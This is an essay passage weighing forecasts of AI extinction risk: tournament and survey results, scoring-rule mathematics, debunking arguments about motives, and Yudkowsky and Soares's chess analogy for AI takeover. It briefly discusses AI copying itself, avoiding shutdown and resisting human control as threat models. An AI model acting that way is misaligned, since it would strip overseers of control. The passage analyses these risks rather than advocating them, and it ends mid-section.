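The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prize money, so for questions about the years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which scored participants on how well they predicted other participants' answers. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people.

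The institute points out that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another's answers, and that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Predicting what your friends will say is a different skill from predicting what AI will do, so B would need more than these scores to show that the most skilful forecasters worry least.

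The tournament also tested whether the two groups could persuade each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. If the groups had treated each other as equals, as Connie treated Steadman, their forecasts would have moved closer together.

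The format may be partly to blame. One participant, commenting on the announcement, remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for teammates' replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Karger and colleagues suggest, less flatteringly, that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought because forecasts about 2100 wouldn't be scored soon enough to embarrass them. They found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. These findings count mainly against the concerned, although the sceptics didn't change their minds either.

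### How the forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

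| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, these likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65, a strong reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI progress. But all four resulted from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so together they are much weaker evidence than four independent outcomes would be.

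The experts' advantage may also come from a general habit of expecting rapid technological progress. That expectation hurt a different set of experts on green technology, where the superforecasters were too optimistic and the experts even more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

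Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the third percentile among the participants. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

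The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. This limits what we can infer about catastrophes from their success, because a rule that always predicts no change would be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened.

### What the scores support

If AI experts are untrustworthy because they misjudged AI, as B argues, then superforecasters, who misjudged it more, are untrustworthy too. Superforecasters do have an older record that B could cite, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, but it was a poor guide to how they would do on AI.

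The scores don't establish A's 3% either. The institute checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. With only 38 questions, it could have missed a weak connection, but at present nobody can say whether better forecasters are more or less worried about these risks.

A can still argue that the superforecasters' figure was low because they expected slow progress, and that they were wrong about the progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 again, this time assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The median rose from 2% to 6% among the AI experts who answered, and from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters. So correcting the superforecasters' timing might multiply their estimate by four or five, but it would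 still be well below the experts'. Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do once it existed.

Small estimates from either group deserve caution. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that when the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, most of whom had thought about the subject before, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect would be larger than the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

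The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. B may accept the superforecasters' figure and reject their priorities, but can't say they think there is nothing to worry about.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of eleven concerned participants, who ended at 20%, and eleven sceptics, who ended at 0.12%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended. The two sides read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant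 spent 31.

The concerned had started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%, so the gap narrowed slightly, but not mainly because of the discussion. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4's release. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that they weren't simply misunderstanding each other.

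The organisers also asked both sides to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the two sides expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

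The two sides agreed about more than one would expect from their figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants were more willing to follow such arguments, and they started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives.

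So each side had a reason for distrusting the other that was unrelated to track records. The sceptics' reason is consistent, since a person can distrust long chains of theory without distrusting every forecast. But it also applies to their own long-range reasoning. A sceptic who explains why AI will take until 2450 to overtake humanity also needs several steps, unless the date rests only on the expectation that things usually change slowly.

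Some of the sceptics didn't find their own figures comforting. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

### Worried forecasters and the year 2025

Many of the people who fear AI most have made short-range forecasts that anyone can now check. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would do in 2025. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

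| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

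These results give little support to sceptics who say that worried people always exaggerate. The worried forecasters were close on mathematics, too high on one test and too low on two others, and they expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. They did overestimate how much the public would worry.

These forecasters were looking one year ahead instead of three, so it would be unfair to conclude that they are better than the people in the tournament. As in the tournament, the camps were about equally accurate in the short run, with people who expected human-level machines by 2030 doing about as well as those who expected them later.

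People can find forecasters with good records who agree with them. Another commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that some of the best performers in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, including Metaculus and a team called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that someone who shared those higher estimates was more likely to notice the pattern. B's choice of superforecasters deserves the same suspicion if B looked up their estimate before deciding to trust them.

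### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute launched in June 2025 and surveys every month, is the best current source on what both groups think. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three surveys the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts usually expected faster progress.

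Both groups still underestimated AI progress on some tests. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models together had solved three.

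By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had come to expect some advances in AI sooner than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as affordable AI that does better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. For AI that succeeds four times out of five on software tasks that take an expert eight hours, the experts said 2030 and the superforecasters 2028.

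The same survey asked how long such tasks would be by the end of 2026. Both groups' median forecasts were about three and a half hours, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

People who relied on superforecasters because those forecasters expected slow progress now have to accept their faster timelines or find another reason to expect slow progress. Superforecasters are also now hard to cite as reassurance about lesser dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%.

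In that survey, the experts' estimates of the larger risks also depended on how fast AI progresses. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A critic can't consistently reject these experts as alarmists and also cite the 2% as proof that the danger is small.

### The small print of a forecast

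In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

Panellists who gave low figures noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and many thought that current AI couldn't produce the new concepts needed. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. The president had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about the problems. Those who gave high figures often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was within a year or a year and a half of solving one, later identified as Navier–Stokes.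 OpenAI's system solved that problem in September 2026, so Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though wrong about the company. The institute's president was badly wrong, despite having less interest in promoting AI.

Yet the pessimists will probably get better scores for 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which it won't do until at least two years after a solution has been published and mathematicians have generally accepted it. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. A forecaster who foresaw that solution but overlooked the rule, and said 90% for 2027, will get a Brier score of 0.81, while one who said 0% in the belief that computers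 can't do real mathematics will get a perfect score of 0.

Anyone who picks forecasters by their scores therefore needs to know what the questions were. Mayland found the rule, and finding such details is part of what makes superforecasters good, but this skill at reading questions gives them no special insight into AI.

The panel's first survey also had a problem with question wording. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the white paper reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Critics noticed that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would say it had happened if it did and 10% would say so if it didn't. She should answer 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, even though her probability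 of rapid progress is 20%. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording.

Another complaint was that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that respondents could not choose anything slower. The institute replied that respondents only had to pick the best-fitting scenario, and agreed to make this clearer. It also had a good reason to ask about the panel's future opinion, because it can check the answer in 2030. But the 23% is not a reliable measure of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

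### Can a record reveal exaggerated fears?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, because track records don't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event.

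Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F, the better forecaster, would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and about a trillion to have the same chance with the Brier score.

The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. F's average advantage per event is about ε²/4 on the log score and ε³/3 on the Brier score, or 0.000025 and 0.0000003. Luck adds a variance of about 0.1 to the score on each event, and averaging over N events reduces its typical effect to √(0.1/N). For this to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives the two figures.

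But they assume that F and G forecast different events, so that each has their own luck. Tournaments normally ask everybody the same questions. F and G then give identical answers on the 99% of events with probabilities above 1%, and get identical scores whatever happens. That luck cancels out, and only the events below 1% matter. The variance of the difference between their scores is then about ε²/4 for the log score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, F's average advantage has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so:

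N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² (log score)

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε² (Brier score)

With a floor of 1%, that is about 108,000 events for the log score and 81,000 for the Brier score. These figures are rough because only about a thousand of those events would have probabilities below 1%, and only about five of that thousand would happen. But they are roughly a thousand times and ten million times smaller, respectively, than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

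Nobody has answered 100,000 forecasting questions, so an ordinary record still won't expose G. But a tournament of about a thousand questions could, if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. Suppose G gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

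So people can sometimes detect exaggerated fears. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument about AI is that forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record is no reason to believe the claim. A thousand well-judged forecasts about rare floods and coups might give us just as little reason to trust the same forecaster about extinction by AI.

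Because the log score penalizes a mistaken 0% so severely, they also conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of the range. But they acknowledge in a footnote that these scoring rules reward reporting the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%. That is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, even though it looks inflated next to one in a million.

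### Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for superforecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the estimates deserves much trust. They add that if we trust them at all, we should prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts', because past research has found trained forecasters to be more accurate than specialists.

This argument resembles the pattern at the start of the section, but the "if" makes it different. They don't rely on 0.38%, which they say may be a vast overestimate. They argue that anyone who believes forecasting skill carries over to AI should, by that standard, listen to the people with the best records. As an internal critique, this is consistent with the example of the aliens.

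The remark is less consistent if Narayanan and Kapoor mean it as their own advice. The research they refer to is about other subjects, and they have just argued that a forecasting record in one subject is no evidence of accuracy about AI extinction. The tournament's results, which came out a year after their essay, also weaken the remark's factual claim. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could drop the remark without weakening their main argument.

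Someone who quotes only the remark, to argue that the risk is 0.38% and therefore negligible, does not have that defense. Their argument depends on the figure being right, but the figure comes from an essay that says nobody can know whether it is.

Narayanan also co-wrote the expert panel's white paper, along with many others. This is consistent with the essay, because most of the panel's early questions were about the kind of checkable milestone that the essay accepts, such as how well AI would do on a mathematics test and how much electricity it would use.

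## Explaining forecasts by the forecaster's motives

People can also dismiss a forecast without looking at anyone's record, by explaining why the forecaster would want to believe it. A father who thinks his daughter is the best violinist in her school would probably think so however she played, so a stranger can't learn anything about her playing from his opinion. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Its premise is that the process behind a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, and its conclusion is that the belief deserves no weight.

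Both sides in the AI debate explain the other's forecasts by the forecasters' motives. Sceptics say that people who warn of catastrophe have a religious cast of mind, want to fit in with their worried friends, or have something to sell. People worried about AI risk say that sceptics have money in AI, have careers to protect, or can't bear to think about the danger.

Even if the people warning about AI are in a doomsday cult, B can't conclude from this that AI will be safe. In the same way, a father's bias toward his daughter isn't evidence that she plays badly. If B dismisses the warnings, B should only return to the estimate B had before hearing them.

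### Lewis and the bank balance

C. S. Lewis complained about this habit in 1941. In his example, a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. Anyone who wants to know whether this is wishful thinking has to check his sums first. His wishes are relevant only if the sums are wrong, in which case they may explain the mistake.

Lewis used the term "Bulverism" for explaining why someone holds a mistaken view without first showing that it is mistaken. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concluded that he could dismiss people's arguments without refuting them.

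Forecasts about AI are harder to check than sums, so Lewis's advice needs a qualification. A forecaster's motives matter when a reader takes the forecast on trust. If a reader believes Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" because Hubinger works at Anthropic, it is sensible to ask what Hubinger gains by saying it. Hubinger's motives don't affect whether the arguments for such a figure are sound, so a reader who has studied those arguments doesn't need to ask.

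After Jacob Coxon's warning, Marcus defended him against a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He also rejected the claim that Coxon was an entry-level employee, since Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus accepted Coxon as a witness to what people inside the companies think, but disputed his prediction.

### A bias for every opinion

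Scott Alexander's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) points out that one can find a bias to explain almost any opinion. People might support colonising the moon because they grew up on science fiction, or because aerospace companies lobby for it. They might oppose it because they dislike technology, or because they are Democrats and Donald Trump supported it. Alexander adds that people can invent a bias on the spot. For example, "anti-tech populism" may be a real bias or just a rude name for wanting to regulate technology companies.

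People also tend to notice only the biases that work against them. In an experiment Alexander describes, supporters of Israel and of Palestine watched the same video about the conflict. Its makers had tried to keep it neutral, but each group thought it favoured the other side.

If B holds that any bias disqualifies a view, B's reassurance is open to the same objection as the warnings. B may find extinction too horrible to contemplate, dislike the people who warn about it, or have a pension invested heavily in technology shares. Such a strict rule would also disqualify nearly everyone's opinion about anything. B could instead hold that the more biased a view's holders are, the more we should discount it. But then B has to show that the people who are worried are *more* biased, and naming one of their motives doesn't show that.

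It isn't clear that people with a stake in a question deserve less trust. Alexander imagines a tobacco executive arguing with a scientist about whether cigarettes are dangerous, and a Jew arguing with King Edward about whether to expel the Jews from England. We should discount the executive, but it would be monstrous to discount the Jew for having more at stake than the king. People with a stake are often biased and often better informed, and AI researchers are probably both.

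### Danger as a sales pitch

The most common way to debunk AI warnings is to call them marketing. In 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, critics called it hype. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, more than 350 people signed the statement, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

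The charge that warnings about AI serve as marketing returned after Coxon's resignation. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that the most valuable companies in history need to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. On this argument, people who believe AI could destroy civilisation will also believe it can do routine tasks such as answering emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares to the public at the time, so they had a lot to gain from looking powerful.

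Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that a warning can be good advertising and also true. He says the warnings help sales "intentional or not", which is a claim about their effect. But to debunk the warnings, a critic has to show that people would give them even if there were no danger.

Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere either. He suggests another way the danger is useful to the companies. When people ask why anybody would build something with a 10% chance of killing everyone, the companies can answer that if careful people don't build it, careless people will. A belief can be sincere and still be popular because it is convenient, so sincerity alone doesn't refute the debunking argument.

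Seymour also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that the fear of extinction depends on forgetting this. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether anyone makes money from AI. A faulty thermostat can overheat a house without having any goals, so the argument isn't obviously good.

There is little evidence that talk of extinction sells AI. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such talk explains why technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy, since they already had power and money. They add that the warnings strengthen the case for regulation. Most big companies don't seem to regard AI's dangers as good publicity. *Unmitigated?* (2026) estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledge no AI risks in public, and finds that companies rarely mention the most severe ones, apart from weapons and cyberattacks.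 But most of those companies don't sell AI models. Companies in the information sector acknowledged the most risks, perhaps because talk of danger sells their products or because they know more about the risks.

The marketing explanation is also too easy to apply. People attribute a tobacco company's claim that its product is safe to the profit motive. If they attribute an AI company's warning to the same motive, the explanation fits whatever a company says and can't help anyone work out which statements are true.

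### People with nothing to sell

Coxon's case looks like a good test of the marketing explanation. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The test is imperfect because he still holds shares in OpenAI, which might benefit if the public came to believe AI is extremely powerful. But if he had only wanted to get rich, he would probably have stayed two more months.

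People with even less to gain have also worried about AI. Many of the computer scientists polled in 1972 did, and although they may have wanted research grants, they had no AI products to sell. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament weren't selling AI either, and they also saw some risk of catastrophe. So marketing might explain why a company publicises its fears, but it can't explain why so many other people share them.

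A critic can also attribute a different motive to these forecasters, such as a need for religion. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) identifies four building blocks of the hype about chatbots, one of which is praising AI as either an apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling. This describes how people talk, and the resemblance to religion is often real, but a prediction that sounds religious may still be based on evidence.

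A critic may end up attributing executives' warnings about AI to greed, employees' warnings to sincere self-deception and outsiders' warnings to faith. Each explanation could be right, but a critic who is ready to supply a new motive whenever the last one doesn't fit is no longer testing those explanations against the evidence. People worried about AI risk could use the same method to dismiss every sceptic.

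### Vinsel's complaint

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted by Seymour. Such critics believe promoters' claims about what a product can do, but respond with horror instead of excitement. According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Vinsel thinks they do this to make the dangers look bigger.

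*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of software that supposedly reads emotions from faces. US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. This fear assumes that the software works, which is what its makers want buyers to think. It also draws attention away from the harm that unreliable software can do, for instance to someone it wrongly labels as hostile.

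This complaint is stronger than the usual debunking because it is mostly about whether the product works. Anyone can test whether the software recognises anger, and if it doesn't, Merkley's fear was misplaced whatever his motives. For the same reason, the complaint fails wherever the promoters are right. Computers have now checked the proofs, so someone who worries about what AI could do with advanced mathematics is not just repeating marketing claims.

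### Who becomes an AI researcher

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more careful debunking in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, one that doesn't accuse anyone of lying or greed. They point out that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who keep telling them so. If people think a technology is that powerful, it is rational for them to think it might do terrible harm. They add that giving a high probability of doom has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment to the cause.

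They suspect a milder effect among forecasters. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that worries a good deal about existential risk, and people who fear AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. In other subjects, results would reveal a group's bias. If election forecasters always favoured the incumbent, for example, anyone could see it after a few elections. Forecasts about extinction aren't corrected this way, so people may keep the opinions they arrived with.

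This explanation is plausible, but it discredits the forecasts less than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the step from "AI is enormously powerful" to "AI might be very dangerous" is rational. On their account, only the belief in AI's power is suspect, and people can check that belief against what AI systems do. The same selection should also fill the field with people who expect AI to do enormous good, and it evidently has. Selection may have raised the superforecasters' estimate, which was still well below the AI experts', but nobody knows by how much.

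Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find those reasons less persuasive. They also set them aside because high estimates are the ones people use to justify restricting freedom, so the burden of proof is on those who make high estimates.

That is a consistent position on who has to persuade whom before a government passes a law, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk. If a bathroom scale has one fault that adds weight and another that subtracts it, correcting only the first gives the wrong weight, however good the reason for caring more about it. A reader who takes the essay's list of upward biases as evidence that the true risk is low makes the same mistake by ignoring the downward biases.

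### Which arguments people find

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, is more concerned about bias in the available arguments than in the people who weigh them. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere writes that a small, clever community has spent years looking for reasons to fear AI, and that no community has put the same effort into looking for reasons not to. Someone who sincerely weighs all the published arguments may therefore find the case for worry stronger, even if the undiscovered arguments would reverse that conclusion.

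A colleague of Sempere's compares this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on arguing against it, so believers have a prepared answer to every common objection, while their critics often haven't heard the best arguments for Christianity. Similarly, people who hear the case that AI is dangerous and think it is nonsense usually go and do something else. If they had to spend years on the subject, the sceptical case might become much stronger.

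Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and a person working full-time for a year finds a tenth of the arguments their side has not yet discovered. If the worried side has put in 30 person-years and the sceptical side three, the worried side will have found 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, of its arguments, and the sceptics 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A fair-minded reader will see nine or ten arguments from the worried side and two or three from the sceptics, although the two cases are equally strong.

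The distortion fades with time. After 300 years of work on one side and 30 on the other, the worried side will have found nearly all its arguments and the sceptics about 96% of theirs, even though the worried side has still done ten times as much work. How much Sempere's point matters therefore depends on how thoroughly people have already searched for arguments. AI keeps changing, which gives both sides new arguments to find.

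Sempere also suspects that social pressure plays a part. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people worried about AI live, often become more worried themselves. Sempere notes that cutting people off from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to adopt a group's beliefs, whether those are true or false. But people who move there also hear more of the arguments and meet more of the people who build AI, which would also make them more worried if the danger were real.

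Sempere concludes that something has gone wrong when people treat doom as nearly certain. He describes meeting someone who put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96% but did badly on a test of judging probabilities. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe, though, and puts the chance of doom at around 10% himself. A colleague points out that defenders of evolution, who were right, also compiled long lists of replies to creationists.

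### Measuring a bias

*Caution On Bias Arguments* lists some conditions under which it is fair to bring up a bias. The bias may be surprising news, as when the company that makes a drug also ran the study showing that the drug works, or somebody may have measured it. It also helps if there is a less biased source to turn to, such as a laboratory with no ties to the drug industry. This last condition is hard to meet with AI, because the people with the fewest ties to the field tend to know the least about it.

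Surveys of AI researchers show what a measurement would involve. Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics have accused a well-known survey by AI Impacts of non-response bias, which arises when the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 300 of 900 researchers are worried about extinction. If 40% of the worried researchers reply to a survey and only 20% of the others do, each group will send 120 replies, and half of the respondents will be worried, compared with a third of the field.

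To detect this, the organisers could randomly pick some of the 660 people who didn't reply and pay them enough that nearly all answer. In this example they would find that about 27% were worried, instead of half, and could work out the true figure of one third. A cheaper method is to check whether some groups, such as young people or academics, were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues made similar comparisons for their 2023 survey, but these can miss a difference in worry between people who are otherwise alike.

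Similar tests could settle some of the other disputes. Somebody could test Sempere's suspicion by paying a team of able sceptics to work on their case for several years, then showing both cases to people who had never thought about AI. One could test the marketing explanation by comparing the estimates of employees who own shares in AI companies with those of equally expert people who don't.

Once someone has measured a bias, correcting for it is often better than discarding the opinion. For example, the dates people volunteer for human-level AI are about a decade earlier than survey answers, so a reader can add ten years to a volunteered date and still learn something from it.

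If a bias fully explained the worry, the survey would provide no evidence about AI, and readers should return to their earlier estimate rather than conclude that AI is safe.

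## Warnings of catastrophe that face the same charge

People who warn about AI also discount forecasts and evidence they disagree with, so A can make B's mistake. Suppose A says that nobody can know what a superintelligent machine would do, and that it will therefore kill everyone. This is B's argument with a different conclusion. If nobody can know what the machine would do, A can't know that it will kill everyone.

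### Predicting the winner

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, looks open to this charge. Its title is an unqualified forecast, but they write that the preferences of a mature AI would be "practically impossible to predict".

They answer the charge on the book's website, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* If they played chess against the program Stockfish, they couldn't predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as Stockfish does, but they could easily predict that it would win. Yudkowsky's older essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives a more everyday example. When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't guess a single turn, but you are confident that you'll arrive. People who write about AI call this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor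 Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that when a program is intelligent enough, we become less sure what it will do next and surer how things will end.

So a person can consistently say that nobody can predict a superintelligence's actions and that we can predict it will win. But these examples work only because we know what the chess program and the driver are trying to do. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that he can predict the result of Garry Kasparov's games because he understands Kasparov's goals, and that the friend who is driving has to want you to catch your flight. Yet he and Soares say that nobody can predict an AI's preferences. If you don't know where a brilliant driver wants to go, you can predict that the driver will get there, but not where you will end up.

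A better version of the argument doesn't require predicting which preferences an AI will end up with. Suppose a burglar types a random six-digit code into a safe. We can predict that the safe will stay shut without knowing which code he will type, because only one code in a million opens it. Yudkowsky and Soares reason like this when they call an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". If almost any preferences the AI might have would be fatal to us, being unable to predict which ones it will have is no reason to feel safe.

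One of the two further claims this version needs is that training an AI is rather like typing a code at random. But a burglar who has a note of the code with one digit smudged will guess it one time in ten. Developers do try to give their systems good aims, so the dispute is about how far the resulting aims are from the intended ones.

The other claim is that an AI with different aims would kill us. In chess, the rules make the players opponents and define what counts as winning. An AI might want things that don't conflict with what people want, or it might "win" by taking most of the world's resources and leaving everyone alive. There might also be many AI systems with conflicting aims. Chess players also start with equal forces, and top human players can beat a very strong program that starts without its queen. Humanity would start with an advantage over an AI, because it would control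 the power stations and the armies.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives the usual reasons for expecting conflict. Almost any goal takes resources, which are scarce, and people will try to keep control of AI systems that may not want to be controlled. These arguments are reasonable, but they are about AI and don't rely on the example of Stockfish.

The charge of self-undermining therefore fails against Yudkowsky and Soares, who forecast the outcome and deny only that anyone can predict the details. The chess example shows that such a forecast is possible, but not that theirs is right. The charge does succeed against anyone who argues that we should expect doom because a superintelligence is beyond all human understanding.

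### If prediction really is impossible

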